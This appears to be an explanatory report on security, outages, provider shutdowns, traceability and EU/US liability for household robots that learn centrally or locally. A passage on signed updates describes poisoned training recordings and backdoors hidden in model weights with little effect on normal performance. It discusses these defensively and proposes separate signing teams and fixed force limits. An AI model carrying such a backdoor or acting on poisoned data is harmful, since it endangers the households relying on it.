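Uptane adapts The Update Framework to cars, which contain many small computers. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) explains that Uptane divides the administrator's work into five roles, each with its own key. One role signs a frequently renewed statement of what is current, so an attacker can't hide a security fix from the car for long.

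According to *ASSURED* (2018), a main computer in the car downloads and checks the updates for all the others, which then check their own updates again in case an attacker has taken over the main one. Computers too weak for the full check run a shorter one. A household robot needs the same arrangement, because the small controller that enforces safety limits outside the learned model shouldn't accept a file just because the robot's main computer passed it on.

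These designs can also have faults. The 2019 survey cites two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to replay of old versions because the car did not check properly during installation. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) mentions two later mathematical analyses, a proof about Uptane 2.0 by Boureanu and a separate check of the program code on the car's side. Such proofs cover a model of the system or particular properties of its code, but not human mistakes such as an employee leaving a key on a laptop.

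### Why a signed update can still be dangerous

A valid signature proves that the keyholders approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the weights are safe. If a provider unknowingly trains on poisoned recordings, its staff will sign the resulting model, and every robot will accept it because the signature is valid. The same happens if an attacker changes the model on the training servers before the staff sign it.

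Weights are also harder to inspect before signing than ordinary program code. A programmer can read a suspicious instruction to open the front door, but in a trained model that behaviour may be spread over millions of numbers. Huang and colleagues' results show that a backdoor can have little effect on normal performance.

The signatures give more protection if each certifies something different. One keyholder could sign only after confirming which recordings went into training, and another only after a separate team had tested the finished file on its own computers. An attacker would then have to deceive both teams or steal both keys. Testers still can't try every possible trigger, so the fixed limits on force and speed must hold even if the model has been compromised.

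Signed updates also do not prevent misuse of remote access. Azdoufal got his access through the vacuums' ordinary connection, so he did not need an update.

### Robots that never connect

Most of these attacks can't reach a robot that learns at home and never connects to the internet. It sends no recordings that a stranger could view, and it doesn't receive false updates from the provider's servers. An intruder has to enter the home or get within range of the robot's wireless signals, and gains access to only one household's robot. The intruder may still be someone the household knows, such as a former partner, and a provider's security staff would not be there to notice the intrusion.

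But a robot that never connects also misses security repairs. In 2025, South Korean government agencies reported that a flaw in Dreame's X50 Ultra vacuum could let hackers view its camera feed in real time, according to The Verge. When a maker publishes a repair for such a flaw, attackers can study it to find the flaw, which makes robots without the repair easier targets.

Suppose a flaw lets attackers on the internet break into 0.1% of connected robots a day. If the provider repairs a fleet of 100,000 after ten days, attackers will have broken into about 1,000. If the same robots never connect, and someone nearby breaks into one each day, the total takes nearly three years to reach 1,000, but it keeps rising because the flaw is never repaired. A connected fleet may face several new flaws in those three years, so being offline could well be safer overall.

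The worst arrangement is one in which attackers can reach a robot over the internet but it no longer gets security updates, perhaps because its owner refuses them or its maker has stopped issuing them. If attackers got into 0.1% of the remaining uncompromised robots each day, they would get into about 31% of such robots within a year.

A robot that learns locally can still receive repairs. It can download signed updates without sending any recordings, and an owner who wants no connection at all could load them from a memory stick. The robot checks the signature and version number either way. The household still relies on the provider's signing process, but not on the provider to guard its pictures.

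### Evidence that would settle the comparison

The most useful record would list every known break-in for both designs, with the number of homes exposed per 1,000 robots in use and how long the flaw stayed open. In the Romo case, about 7,000 vacuums were exposed and DJI fully repaired the flaw roughly two weeks after discovering it, but the entry would be incomplete because DJI's statements don't include the date the flaw began.

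Providers could also pay for a direct test of whether local learning is more secure. One team of security testers would attack a central system, and another with the same budget would attack a sample of robots that learn locally. Each team would count the homes it could reach in a month. Local learning would have a real security advantage if the second team had to visit the homes one by one, but would lose most of that advantage if a single flaw let the team into every robot remotely.

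Researchers could repeat Bühler and Schutera's poisoning experiment with 3,200, 32,000 and 320,000 genuine recordings, and with a provider that screens incoming recordings. If three false recordings still disabled the robot, the size of a fleet would offer no protection. If false recordings always had to make up 1% of the total, a large fleet would be much harder to poison than a small one.

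## When the central system is unreachable or closed

A household can also lose access to the central system without an attack, if a server breaks down, a storm cuts the home's connection or the provider goes out of business. How much this affects the household depends on what its robot needs the servers for.

### Four levels of dependence

| The robot needs the server for | After a second without it | After a day | After a year |
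|---|---|---|---|
| Each movement | The robot runs out of movements and has to stop | It has done no chores | It is useless unless someone supplies another server |
| Hard decisions | Only a robot waiting for an answer stops | Ordinary chores continue, but people have to deal with the unusual objects | The robot leaves more and more new things to people |
| Updates only | Nothing stops | Nothing stops, though a fix may arrive late | It has missed a year of new object knowledge and security repairs |
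| Nothing | Nothing stops | Nothing stops | Nothing stops, but it has learned about new products only from its own home |

A robot at the first level can keep working only very briefly without the central system. In Collective Experience Learning, the servers sent each robot about one second of movement at a time. At the other end, DJI's Local Data Mode lets a vacuum clean without the internet once the owner has set it up. Valetudo, which is free software, lets owners run robot vacuums without the maker's cloud.

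One robot can have several levels of dependence on a server at once. A vacuum may steer itself but get its cleaning times from a server. A robot with its whole model on board may still not start until a server confirms that the owner has paid for a subscription. That robot is as dependent as one that needs the server for each movement, though it takes longer to stop working after the server closes.

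### What 99.9% uptime means

A provider that promises 99.9% uptime can be down for nearly nine of the year's 8,760 hours. If the home's internet connection works 99.5% of the time and fails independently of the servers, both are available 0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 99.4% of the time, which leaves the robot without the central system for more than 52 hours a year.

The harm depends on how those hours are spread out. Nine hours could be more than 500 breaks of a minute each. These would hardly delay the washing, but if a robot needs the server for each movement, any of them could interrupt it while it is holding a hot pan. A single nine-hour break could do this at most once per robot, but it could leave a disabled person without help from evening until morning.

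A central outage also affects every home at the same time. Suppose 2,000 robots in a fleet each help someone who can't get out of bed alone. If each robot lost service independently for 0.1% of the time, about two people would be without help at any moment, and a care agency could send someone. But if the servers fail at seven in the morning, all 2,000 people need a carer at once.

Some Petlibro pet feeders failed in this way in August 2026. TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026) attributes the failure to a communication problem between the app, the feeders and the company's servers. According to *Petlibro accused of “gaslighting” users over smart pet feeder outage* (2026), the company declared the outage over 38 hours after first acknowledging it, and some owners reported problems after that. With no other faults that year, 38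 hours of downtime would reduce annual uptime to about 99.6%. A feeding schedule is a few lines of text that a device can easily store on board. A household robot should store the equivalent, such as when to bring someone's medicine and where it is.

### The San Francisco power cut

Robots that need a server only for hard decisions can fail together even when the server is working. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at nearly the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed answers added to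 the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. It doesn't state how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so outsiders can't check how much the backlog contributed. But its explanation of the backlog is plausible, because the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

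A help line for household robots could fail in the same way. Suppose each of 100,000 robots asks one question a day and each answer takes two minutes. If the questions are spread evenly over the day, they keep about 139 people busy, so a provider might have 170 on duty at a time to allow for busy periods. If 5,000 robots meet the same difficulty in the same minute, the last one waits about an hour. If all 100,000 do, the last one waits nearly 20 hours. The provider can't solve this by hiring a few more people, because it sized the help line on the assumption that the robots' questions are unrelated.

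Waymo updated its whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of questions but also removes a human check. Another remedy is to group identical questions. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, and that clearing them may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car independently. If a household provider's software recognised that 5,000 robots were asking about the same new bottle, one person could answer them all in two minutes. A wrong answer would reach all 5,000 robots, so a second person should check it before it is sent.

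A power cut would be harder on household robots than on taxis in one respect, because it usually turns off the home's wireless router. A robot running on its battery would then lose its connection to the server just when it has to deal with dark rooms and a warming freezer. It therefore needs a default action for each kind of question it might ask the server. For most objects, the default can be to leave them where they are.

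### Moxie

Moxie was a small companion robot that talked with children and remembered their interests. Its maker, Embodied, closed after an investor withdrew from a funding round at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied warned owners that the service would probably end within days and that none of the robot's interactive or learning functions would work afterwards. The company offered no refunds and had no staff left to give support.

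IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of Moxie's processing took place on the robot. The remaining 10% seems to have included turning speech into text and composing replies, without which Moxie couldn't hold a conversation. The share of computing done on board is evidently a poor measure of how much a robot depends on a central system.

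Embodied had also stated that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally, but according to Inc. Russia, the company's own chief technology officer created OpenMoxie, a program that does part of the servers' work on a computer in the owner's home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to owners, explained that each robot first had to download one last update from the old servers. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* gives the closing date as 30 January 2025 and suggests that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to install it. In *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, a forum thread, one owner reported missing the deadline for keeping the progress saved in the robot's learning activities.

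The replacement restored many of Moxie's functions. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, lists daily missions, reading and exercise among the activities that work, and several newer activities as missing. Parents can now set the schedule and write simple conversations. But the program needs a paid OpenAI account to understand speech and chat, so Moxie still stops talking if that service is unavailable. A new owner brought Moxie back to market in 2025, but it also closed and directed customers to OpenMoxie.

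### Neato's vacuums

Neato's robot vacuums lost less when their cloud services ended. Vorwerk, the German group that owned Neato, closed the company in 2023. IEEE Spectrum reported that Vorwerk promised five years of parts and service, with enough software support to keep the cloud services working and secure. Vorwerk ended those services in October 2025, about three years early. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) attributes the shutdown to newer security standards and regulations that the old system could no longer meet.

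heise's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud* reports that owners of Neato robot vacuums lost app control, cleaning schedules and mapping functions. They can still press a button on the vacuum to have it clean the whole house, but they can no longer use the app to choose which rooms it cleans and when. One owner found that his two vacuums were now worth 18 euros each.

Nearly 4,700 people petitioned Vorwerk to restore the service or publish the source code. Vorwerk considered publishing the code but declined for the time being, because it would have to separate out intellectual property and parts that overlap with its other products. Volunteers wrote a replacement, Vacuula, without Vorwerk's code. mobiFlip's *Neato-Saugroboter* reports that Vacuula brings back maps, cleaning zones and schedules on many models. Owners have to keep their own server running at all times, because the project offers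 no public one.

The Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation in April 2026 after consumers complained. The same month, according to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*, Vorwerk offered a free new vacuum to European customers who had bought a Neato since May 2023 and had actively used its cloud features. In November the authority made a wider offer binding. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Vorwerk*, customers who had bought their vacuum since October 2020 could exchange it for a new one or a 500-euro voucher, and the companies committed to guaranteeing digital services for ten years. This is generous compensation for the machine, but it came more than a year after the shutdown. It also depended on a parent company that was still in business, whereas Embodied's customers had nobody to claim from.

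A service can also become unreachable in one country while it keeps running elsewhere. Sibnet.ru's *Умная техника в России «съехала с катушек»* reports that owners in Russia could no longer control their robot vacuums, kettles and other devices through apps, possibly because the state was blocking foreign cloud services.

### What a robot needs to outlive its provider

The robot needs a complete model, including the weights, that runs on its own computer and starts without a server check. If the model is too large for that, it should at least run on a computer the household can buy. Even if the robot normally uses a better model in the cloud, a smaller one that lets it clear the table and put away the shopping would be enough as a backup.

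The household also needs its own copy of the map of the home, the records of what belongs to whom, and any adapters. A new provider can supply general object knowledge, but nobody else has these data. Readable records are the easiest to move, because another maker's robot can use "the blue mug belongs to Ana" whatever model it runs. An adapter is worth saving only with the shared model it was trained on. The robot should make the copy regularly, because a failing provider may not know how long its servers will keep running, as Embodied didn't. Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved or to transfer them to any buyer of the company, but neither would give a family its own copy.

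The third requirement is published interfaces, which describe the messages and file formats the robot uses so that other people can write a replacement for the servers. Vacuula's developers had to work without proper support from the maker. According to Vacuula's project page, on some models the program reads the vacuum's serial interface and needs particular versions of its built-in software. An interface that runs through the provider's cloud does not meet this requirement. For troubleshooting, Home Assistant's *Neato Botvac* advised people who controlled their vacuums from home automation software to check that the robot was online and available in Neato's app.

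A robot that accepts only files signed by its provider is well protected while the provider exists, but after the provider closes, it also rejects repairs from anyone else. The provider could prepare a final signed update that lets the owner choose a new signer, and leave it with an independent organisation that releases it only if the provider closes. An attacker who obtained that update early could use it to take over robots, so the robot should also require someone to press a button on its body before installing it.

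Providers have to arrange all this while they still have staff and money. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies often design the start of people's relationship with a social robot carefully but pay far less attention to its end. A simple test of these arrangements would be to block a few trial robots from the provider's servers for a month and record which chores they can still do.

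### Does a robot without updates go stale?

A robot that keeps working without its provider will have increasingly outdated knowledge of the objects around it. That isn't a reason to make it depend on a server, because a robot that needs the server for each movement stops working entirely if the provider closes. A robot that can work alone can still accept updates whenever they are available.

How soon an outdated model becomes a problem depends on what the household buys. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 objects in a home, the family replaces 100 of them a year, and ten of each year's new objects are too unfamiliar for the old model. After five years, the model would be unable to cope with at most 50 objects, or 5%. A family that likes new gadgets would reach 5% much sooner. Local learning would reduce the number, because a person can name a new object for the robot or talk it through the steps.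 A provider could measure how quickly a model actually becomes outdated by running two-year-old weights on this month's recordings and comparing their errors with the errors they made when new.

Personal object knowledge goes out of date faster, since people move things every day, but the robot can update it without a provider.

Dangerous products are the more serious problem, because one of those 50 objects may be a pressure cooker that looks like a stockpot. Force limits and a pressure-pin sensor still work with an outdated object model, but nobody warns the robot about newly discovered hazards. If the provider had published the format of its safety facts, a consumer organisation could supply these warnings, and the owner could load them without connecting the robot to the internet.

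## Who can check and answer for what a robot has learned

A robot that works in one home for ten years will learn many things that no engineer tested. The household may want to check that knowledge before relying on it. If the robot hurts someone, an investigator has to find out what it had learned, and a court may have to decide who pays. A central system makes this easier because the whole fleet runs one version, whereas 100,000 robots that learn locally will soon have 100,000 versions. The provider can test the shared version before release and trace it afterwards.

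### One version or 100,000

With a central system, the provider runs a safety test once per release. If that test takes one real robot 40 hours, testing 100,000 local versions would take four million hours, or about 457 years for one robot working day and night. Many of those versions would also change again the next night.

If each robot learns on its own, inspectors who examine 300 randomly chosen robots and find no dangerous habit can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet have it. In a fleet of 100,000, nearly 1,000 homes could still have a robot with the habit. If the robots share one model, inspectors only need to examine one copy of the weights.

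Supporters of local learning can answer that engineers don't need to test everything a robot learns if they test the limits on its learning. For example, a fixed program could keep the grip force on pans between 5 and 40 newtons and make the robot lift any new pan one centimetre and check for slipping before carrying it. All 100,000 robots would then stay within a range that engineers tested before the sale, whatever each robot learned.

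Testing every allowed setting works well for a few measurable quantities. Testing a force at every whole newton from 5 to 40 takes 36 tests, but ten quantities with ten settings each have ten billion combinations. A robot can also obey every limit and still leave a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the hob, where a child can reach it.

The supporters can also point out that a provider tests its one version in very few of the homes where it will run. If 1,000 of 100,000 homes take part in the trial, the other 99% receive a version that nobody has tried there. A robot's record of lifting a family's own pan 500 times without dropping it is better evidence about that pan than tests in a laboratory that never had one. By the usual statistical rule, the robot's chance of dropping the pan is probably below 0.6%. Any robot can build up such a record, but it applies only to the version that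 did the lifting. A robot on a shared model must therefore start a new record with each release, while one that learns locally does so only when it changes how it lifts the pan.

Local robots can also do much of the testing themselves. The provider could give each robot the same 3,000 test pictures, covering all the dangerous objects, and have it test itself on them after every night's learning. At a tenth of a second per picture, this would take five minutes. A robot that failed would go back to its previous version, and no recordings would leave the home. However, these pictures test recognition and show little about how the robot handles things.

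Counting versions therefore overstates the central system's advantage. An owner can check a record such as "the blue mug belongs to Ana" by reading it, and fixed limits on force and speed guard against the most obvious dangers. The central system does have an advantage for learned movements, because nobody can read them, and limits and stored pictures test them only partly.

### What a record of learning should contain

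To trace a fault, an investigator needs to know what the robot had learned by the time of the accident and where that knowledge came from.

| Entry | Central system | Robot that learns locally |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Number and digital fingerprint of the weights | Fingerprints of the adapter, the household records and the shared model underneath |
| Data | Which recordings, from which robots, and who labelled them | Which recordings, demonstrations or spoken corrections, and who gave them |
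| Tests | Results of each test, with dangerous objects listed separately | Results of the robot's own tests |
| Reach | Which robots received the update | This robot only |
| Time | When each robot started and stopped using the version | When this robot started and stopped using it |

The record also has to show who was controlling the robot. A product liability lawyer's article on Mondaq (July 2026) reports that 1X's NEO ships with roughly 60–70% autonomy and that a human operator wearing a headset does the rest. If an operator was controlling the robot when an accident happened, what the robot had learned may not have contributed to it.

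A robot has enough storage for most of this, since saving a 160-megabyte adapter every night takes about 58 gigabytes a year. Video is much larger, so the robot could keep only the last few minutes and save them permanently after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop. It should also stop learning then and lock a copy of its current weights, because another night's training could overwrite the version that was running at the time.

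Both designs leave the evidence with someone who may have a reason to change it. In a central system, the provider holds the evidence and may have to pay compensation. When each robot learns on its own, the holder could be the owner, who may have taught the robot a dangerous habit. One remedy is to include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Each week, the robot could send the latest fingerprint to an independent organisation. This would expose later changes to the log without revealing anything about the home.

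### A dropped pan

Suppose a family buys a heavy cast-iron pan of a new make. Their robot learns to lift it, but ten days later it drops the pan, full of hot soup, and scalds a guest.

In the central design, the robot was running version 214. The update record shows that the provider trained this version on 412 recordings of the pan, all of them with the pan less than half full. The investigator loads the version onto a test robot and has it lift a full pan 1,000 times. It drops the pan 30 times, while the previous version, which used both hands for unfamiliar pans, drops it twice. The drop rate has risen from 0.2% to 3%, so the chance that the update caused this accident is about

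1 − 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 93%.

This assumes that the test lifts resemble the lift in the kitchen. The saved camera and force recordings might show a difference, such as a wet handle.

In the local design, the owner had shown the robot a one-handed lift six times with an empty pan, and the robot trained an adapter overnight. If the robot kept a log and a copy of the adapter, the investigator can run the same test. They can also remove the adapter to compare the robot's behaviour before and after training. Without the copy, the investigator can retrain on the six demonstrations if the recordings still exist, but training usually involves random choices, so the robot may learn a different grip.

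| Question | Central system | Local learning with a log | Local learning without a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version dropped the pan? | Version 214 | The saved adapter | Unknown if the robot has learned since |
| Where did the grip come from? | 412 recordings of pans less than half full | Six demonstrations with an empty pan | The owner may remember |
| Did the learning cause the drop? | Probably | The same test can show this | Nobody can tell with much confidence |
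| Are other homes at risk? | Those with version 214 and the same pan | Those whose owners taught a similar grip, but nobody has a list of them | Unknown |

The central system is clearly better on the last question. Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to one dated release and correct every car that had it. After the local accident, the provider could warn all its customers about teaching with empty pans, but it couldn't tell which of their robots had learned the grip.

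Designs that combine a shared model with learning on each robot need both kinds of record. When an update to the shared model stops an old adapter from working properly, the only way to find the conflict is to compare when the two were installed.

### EU rules on machines that keep learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that amendments to EU law on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, left this date unchanged. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must now write the detailed AI requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation itself. These requirements must be equivalent to those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

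The regulation already relies on limits set before the sale. The manufacturer must assess foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. Even while learning, the machine must not change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation. A robot could learn a new grip, for example, but only if the grip created no hazard. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The task limit may barely restrict household robots, because a manufacturer could define the task as "housework".

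These rules may not cover household robots at all. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum seems to be such an appliance, but a two-armed robot that cooks and carries people's medicine is less clearly one. An excluded robot would still have to meet other EU safety rules, but not these rules on learning.

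The regulation's list of definitions also doesn't include "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that the term depends on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. On that reading, the term might cover a robot whose weights change only when the provider sends an update. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* welcomes the attention to evolving behaviour but finds that the regulation does not regulate robots comprehensively.

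The logging rules would only partly help someone investigate the dropped pan. The robot must log each version of safety software it receives and keep that record for five years after the upload. If the robot's behaviour evolves, it must also keep data about its safety software's decisions for one year. The program that limits force clearly counts as safety software, but a learned grip may not, since its purpose is to lift pans. The log could then show that the limiter worked correctly but not why the robot held the pan with one hand. The regulation separately requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their installed software. This may cover a new adapter, but machines don't have to record which demonstrations produced it.

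### Who pays for the guest's burn

The guest could claim compensation from the manufacturer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, 2024). It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Earlier robots remain under the 1985 directive, but a large enough update might bring one under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as new from the time of the modification. Each member state has to write the new directive into its own law.

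The guest has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the burn. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court has to consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, provided these are within the manufacturer's control.

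That plainly covers version 214. It probably covers the local adapter too, because the directive's introductory text mentions machine-learning algorithms and treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it. A robot that learns a dangerous grip from six ordinary demonstrations with an empty pan is arguably defective, because a manufacturer should expect a family to teach it that way. The manufacturer could argue that its learning program worked properly and the owner taught it badly, and a court might accept this if the owner had ignored clear warnings. If the robot is defective, the owner's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the guest.

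A manufacturer that chooses local learning probably keeps the liability but may lose the evidence it needs to defend itself. It therefore has a strong reason to limit what its robots can learn and to build in good logs.

The directive also helps claimants who can't explain how a trained model works. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The same presumption applies if the robot lacks logging equipment that the law requires. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the guest needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the burn, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

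If a household robot falls outside the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer may have had no duty to install those logs, in which case their absence wouldn't trigger the presumption. Where the regulation does apply, it requires the decision data to be kept for only one year, while the guest has three years to sue after becoming aware of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A guest who waits 18 months may find that the robot has lawfully deleted the data.

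### When an owner refuses an update

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives owners some control over security updates. Its duties to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and its main rules apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must turn on automatic security updates by default where these suit the product, but owners must have an easy way to turn them off or postpone them. Where technically possible, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. An owner could then accept a security fix for the robot's camera without accepting a new way to lift pans.

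The act doesn't give owners the same choice about new object knowledge. An update that stops the robot forcing a cooker's lid protects people from steam rather than hackers, so it probably isn't a security update. Whether the owner may refuse it depends on the sales contract and consumer law. The act also requires that owners can reset a product to its original state, but a full reset does more than undo the latest update. It could bring back mistakes that years of updates had corrected and erase what the robot has learned about the household. Providers should let owners roll back ordinary updates and explain which safety fixes this would remove.

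The act lets users opt out of security logs that record some internal activity. An owner who opts out gains privacy but may later lack evidence of who or what changed the robot.

If someone refuses an update, such as the one that stops the robot forcing lids, who bears the risk depends on who gets hurt and when the robot became defective.

If an owner negligently refuses an update and is then scalded, a court may reduce or deny compensation. Waiting two weeks because the update was making robots in other homes break glasses may well be reasonable, but ignoring a clear warning about burns for a year probably isn't.

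An owner's refusal to install an update doesn't reduce a guest's claim, so the manufacturer owes the guest full compensation if the robot was already defective when it left the manufacturer's control. But if the only defect is that the owner didn't install an update the manufacturer supplied, the manufacturer isn't liable, and the guest would have to claim from the owner under national law.

The distinction could be hard to apply. If a new cooker that looks like a stockpot goes on sale and a robot can't tell them apart, it may be unclear whether the robot was defective from the start or became defective only when it needed the update. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version or an update comes out later, which favours the manufacturer. The guest could reply that a robot sold to handle new objects should have stopped when the lid didn't move.

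A sales contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under the directive, so a manufacturer can't make owners accept all the risk by clicking "agree". An owner who waits weeks for a staged release has not refused the update. If the provider holds back a necessary safety fix during that time, the provider controls the delay.

### The United States

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a manufacturer to repair or replace a household robot that presents a substantial hazard, or to refund its price. The Consumer Product Safety Act gives the commission this power but excludes motor vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has the corresponding power over cars, including Waymo's.

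Cars have to meet detailed federal safety standards, and each has an identification number and a registered owner whom the manufacturer can contact. Household robots have no comparable register, so the provider may be unable to find the owner of a robot that never connects. NHTSA also publishes carmakers' defect reports, so outsiders can follow Waymo's recalls from one software release to the next. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally must let a manufacturer comment before it publishes information that identifies the manufacturer's product. A record of household robot faults as detailed as Waymo's is therefore less likely to become public.

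A lawyer writing on Mondaq argues that no coherent US framework governs home robots. In a typical claim, the injured person has to show that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous, but it is unclear what "design" means if the model has kept changing since the sale. The lawyer expects claimants to need decision logs, sensor data and the exact version of the model that was running, and predicts fierce disputes over access to them. Manufacturers' liability insurance may not cover these claims, because the policies are unlikely to anticipate a product whose behaviour changes after sale.

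It is also harder to define a repair order when robots learn locally. If version 214 of the shared system is defective, the Commission can require the manufacturer to replace it on every robot. If the fault is in an adapter that one family trained, recalling the robot model makes sense only if the learning program tends to produce similarly faulty adapters in other homes.

### Tests and rulings that would settle this

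Engineers could test whether limits on movement make local learning safe enough to check. They would let 300 robots learn in different homes for six months, asking some households to teach them badly on purpose. They would then load copies of what the robots had learned onto test robots and try to provoke movements outside the approved range. If none of the 300 broke a limit, they could still cause harm within the limits. Engineers could measure that harm by comparing the robots' accidents with those of 300 robots using a shared model in similar homes.

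A second test would compare how well investigators can trace accidents under each design. A laboratory could stage 20 accidents with each, with causes known only to the organisers, and give independent investigators the logs. If they identified 18 causes with the central system and 17 with local learning, the claim that local learning is untraceable would be wrong. If they identified only five with local learning, regulators would have good reason to require better logs before allowing robots to change their own movements.

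Courts will have to settle the legal questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union could decide whether a home robot with arms is a "household appliance", and whether an adapter trained on the owner's demonstrations is within the manufacturer's control. A case about a robot that never connects would be especially useful, because the manufacturer supplied the learning program but has no direct way to correct what the robot learned. In the United States, the court hearing the first serious injury case could decide whether "design" means the model as sold, the model that caused the injury, or the program that changed the first model into the second.
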